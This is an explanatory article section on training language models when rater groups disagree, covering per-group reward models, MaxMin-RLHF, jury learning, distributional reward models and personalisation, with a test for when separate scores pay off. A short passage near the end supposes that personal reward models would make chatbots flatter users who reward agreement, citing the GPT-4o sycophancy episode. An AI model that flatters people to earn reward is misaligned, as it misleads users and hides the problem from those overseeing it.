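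Publishing separate expert and user scores helps people choose between finished models. But the two scores don't determine which answer a training algorithm should make more likely, so a developer who wants to train on both groups' judgments needs another method.

### Training a reward model for each group

A pooled reward model can be wrong about a minority's preferences more often than it is right. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted about 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the first group fell to 42%, compared with 72% for the larger group.

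If the developer knows who belongs to which group, the remedy is to train a reward model on each group's verdicts. If not, Chakraborty and colleagues propose finding the groups from the verdicts themselves:

1. Start with two reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the model that better predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the verdicts of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the raters stop switching.

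After four rounds, this method had sorted all the simulated raters correctly. Real raters would be harder to sort, since they are less consistent and may not form two clear groups.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) later tested sorting raters into clusters, which narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The two minority groups gained 28 and 33 points, and the majority gained 7. Adding these gains to the starting figures suggests that the majority ended up the worst served, at about 63% accuracy. Accuracy rose for every group, so a developer who looked only at the gap would miss most of the improvement.

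### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues train a model to predict how each person in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, for example eight to patients and four to pharmacists. The system repeatedly draws people to fill those seats and averages their predicted verdicts. Its output is the median of these averages.

The developer can reallocate the seats without collecting new ratings, and can give pharmacists a third of the seats even if they supplied 2% of the data. However, the system would then keep drawing the same few pharmacists, and any errors in predicting their views would have a large effect. A jury makes the weights explicit, but it still produces a single verdict, so it can't avoid the 1.8-point loss in the example with A and B.

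Some recent "juries" consist of AI models instead of simulated people. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that selects AI judges as needed and outperforms fixed panels. But strong AI judges' scores tend to correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8, so adding more judges provides little new information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five copies of a small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. These juries may be useful for catching errors, but they don't represent different groups of people, which was the purpose of the original method.

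### Predicting the spread of opinion

Some reward models predict both how much people will like an answer and how much they will disagree about it. An early example, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a range of scores for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, using comparisons that several people have judged.

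A mean and a standard deviation can't distinguish two opposed camps from a wide range of opinions. If half of a group rates an answer 3 and the other half rates it 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Ratings that form a bell curve can have the same mean and standard deviation, though most of the people who gave them have moderate views. Other models therefore predict the whole distribution. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to do this, and the model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict a distribution with several peaks. It did so more often for answers that people disagreed about more strongly.

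These predictions seem least reliable for the most divisive answers. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) introduces an "Opposition Index" that measures how far raters split into opposed camps. It finds that models often underestimate the index when it is high. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that the scores of reward models and AI judges follow human ratings less closely where people disagree. A sensible use of the predictions is to decide which answers need more human raters.

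Even a perfect prediction for each answer wouldn't show whether separate answers are worthwhile. In the example with A and B, 60% of people value A at 8 and 40% value B at 9. Those could be different people, as in the example, or they could overlap:

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 8 | 5 |
| 40% | 3 | 5 |

Each answer has the same spread of ratings as before, and B still averages 6.6. But if everyone gets their favourite, the average rating is now 7.2 instead of 8.4. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs the same people to rate both answers.

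### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF trains one language model for everyone but tries to make it as good as possible for the group it serves worst. At each step, the algorithm calculates the average reward for each group and trains the model to do better for the group with the lowest average.

In the example with A and B, the method would produce a model that gives A about 44% of the time and B otherwise. Each group would then get an average value of 6.3. This is better for the 60 people than if everyone got B, but it lowers the overall average from 6.6 to 6.3.

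Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of equal size. For one pair of groups, its answers were judged better than the starting model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model, the figures were 56% and 52%. These results are weak evidence about real people because there were only 50 test prompts and GPT-4 both played the raters and judged the answers.

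The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but only the differences between rewards within a group are meaningful. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves those differences unchanged but could change which group appears worst off. Developers therefore need a common reference point, such as setting the average reward for the starting model's answers to zero in each group. A different reference point could lead the algorithm to protect a different group.

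Small groups are also a problem. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority roughly as well as the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the raters. Their alternative learns what the groups have in common from everyone's judgments, then uses each group's own judgments only to learn how much weight that group gives to each quality.

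They tested both methods on simulated groups. In the film review task, everyone liked short reviews but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the maths task, everyone wanted correct solutions, but the majority preferred short ones and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied the minority:

| Minority's share of raters | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
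|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Perfect knowledge of what each group wanted would have given scores of about 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths. Sharing information helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task, sharing did worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own. The maths results are also erratic (MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one), so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

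### Different answers for different people

All the methods so far can produce one model that treats everyone alike. A developer who knows something about each user can instead vary the answers. Brodkey and colleagues do this for overlapping groups, such as people over 50 and people who know a lot about coffee. Training separately for every combination of groups would soon become impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and a dataset of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten people in each.

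Their method instead keeps one recommended mixture of answers for each group and blends the mixtures for someone who belongs to several. In the coffee experiment, this reduced the loss for every group they tested, including one based on coffee expertise. In a second experiment, an AI model played readers of different ages, backgrounds and tastes, and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Using their method instead of one policy for everyone reduced distortion in the worst-served group from 1.36 to 1.07. AI-written personas probably have tidier preferences than real readers, so the coffee results are more informative.

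Personal reward models treat each user separately. Few users will make enough comparisons to train a model from scratch, so these methods also use other people's comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues describe two approaches by Park and colleagues. One clusters similar users, and the other learns a common set of features, such as length and formality, and combines them differently for each person. New users are still a problem because finding people with similar tastes takes a number of ratings, as it did with the jokes that Analytis and colleagues studied.

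### What splitting costs

Each group's scores are based on less data than the pooled score. With 1,000 verdicts on a comparison, the typical random error in the share preferring A is at most 1.6 percentage points. For a group that supplied 100 of those verdicts, it is up to 5 points. The error in Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee shrinks at a similar rate as the amount of data grows, so it is about ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for the whole population.

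Group labels are also crude. Suppose the developer guesses which of the two groups each person belongs to, and is right with probability q for both groups. The average value in the example with A and B is then:

Average value = 4.2 + 4.2q

Perfect guesses give 8.4, and guesses that are right 80% of the time give about 7.6. Below 57%, the developer would do better to give everyone B. A label like "expert" could easily fall short of that if experts disagree as much as film critics do. The developer also has to know or guess the label for every user, not just the raters. Asking people for their age or profession raises privacy concerns, and some won't answer truthfully.

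Personal models could make flattery worse. Suppose 30% of users reward a chatbot for agreeing with them and 70% dislike it. With pooled training, the chatbot would usually learn not to flatter. With personal models, the 30% would each get a chatbot that flatters them, and they may be the people who most need someone to disagree with them. The problem would also be harder to notice. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter everybody, users who disliked it complained within days. If only the people who enjoyed flattery had received it, there might have been few complaints.

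Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Suppose locksmiths want a chatbot to explain how to open a particular lock, and most other people want it to refuse. A rule that only locksmiths get the explanation would be hard to enforce, because anyone can claim to be one. The lock's owner also has an interest in the decision, whoever is asking. A company therefore needs the same refusal policy for all users, as well as a default for users it knows nothing about. The chatbot can adapt its explanations to people's tastes, but it shouldn't change the facts.

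### A test for choosing between one score and several

Before separating the groups' judgments, a developer should check whether one answer would satisfy all the groups. Forced choices between two answers can't show this, because a 50–50 split could mean that everyone likes both or that each half hates the other's favourite. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 people in Malaysia whether AI answers were acceptable. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, many of them about divisive subjects like religion and language. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority.

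Chua and colleagues argue that picking one winner would discard answers that make sense from different cultural points of view. Their examples support this in particular cases, but their finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-approved answers doesn't. Participants accepted 65% of answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. A standard reward model scores every answer instead of keeping only the winner, and the researchers didn't train one to see what it would lose.

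The results show that people often find several answers acceptable, so using a single score does less harm. If both doctors and patients accept an answer, the developer may not need separate versions, even if each group would slightly prefer a different one.

If no such answer exists, the developer can measure what splitting would gain. It needs members of both groups to score the same answers, since comparisons alone don't show how much people care. The test has four steps:

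1. Set aside refusals, matters of fact and anything else that must be the same for everyone.
2. Using half of the raters, find the best single answer to each prompt and each group's favourite.
3. Using the other half, calculate how much higher the average score is when each group gets its favourite.
4. Shuffle the group labels at random and repeat the calculation many times.

The third step uses different raters because an item may be a favourite only because a few of its ratings happened to be high. If the developer used the same ratings to choose the favourites and measure the gain, splitting would seem to help even if the groups had identical tastes. The shuffled results show how large a gain could arise by chance. If the real gain is no larger than most of the shuffled gains, the developer should use one score, or collect more data if the groups are small.

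A gain that passes this test must still be large enough to matter when some people are assigned to the wrong group. In the example with A and B, the gain is 1.8 points if all the group labels are correct, but only about 1.0 if 80% are. The developer should also repeat the test for each type of prompt, because experts and users may want different explanations of a medical result but the same pancake recipe.

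When groups differ over style, developers can often let people choose instead of guessing what they want. A setting for short or detailed answers doesn't require group labels, and a doctor who wants a plain explanation can have one. Settings work less well when people don't know what they are missing. For example, a reader who always picks the short version won't see warnings that appear only in the long one, so developers can put essential warnings in both.
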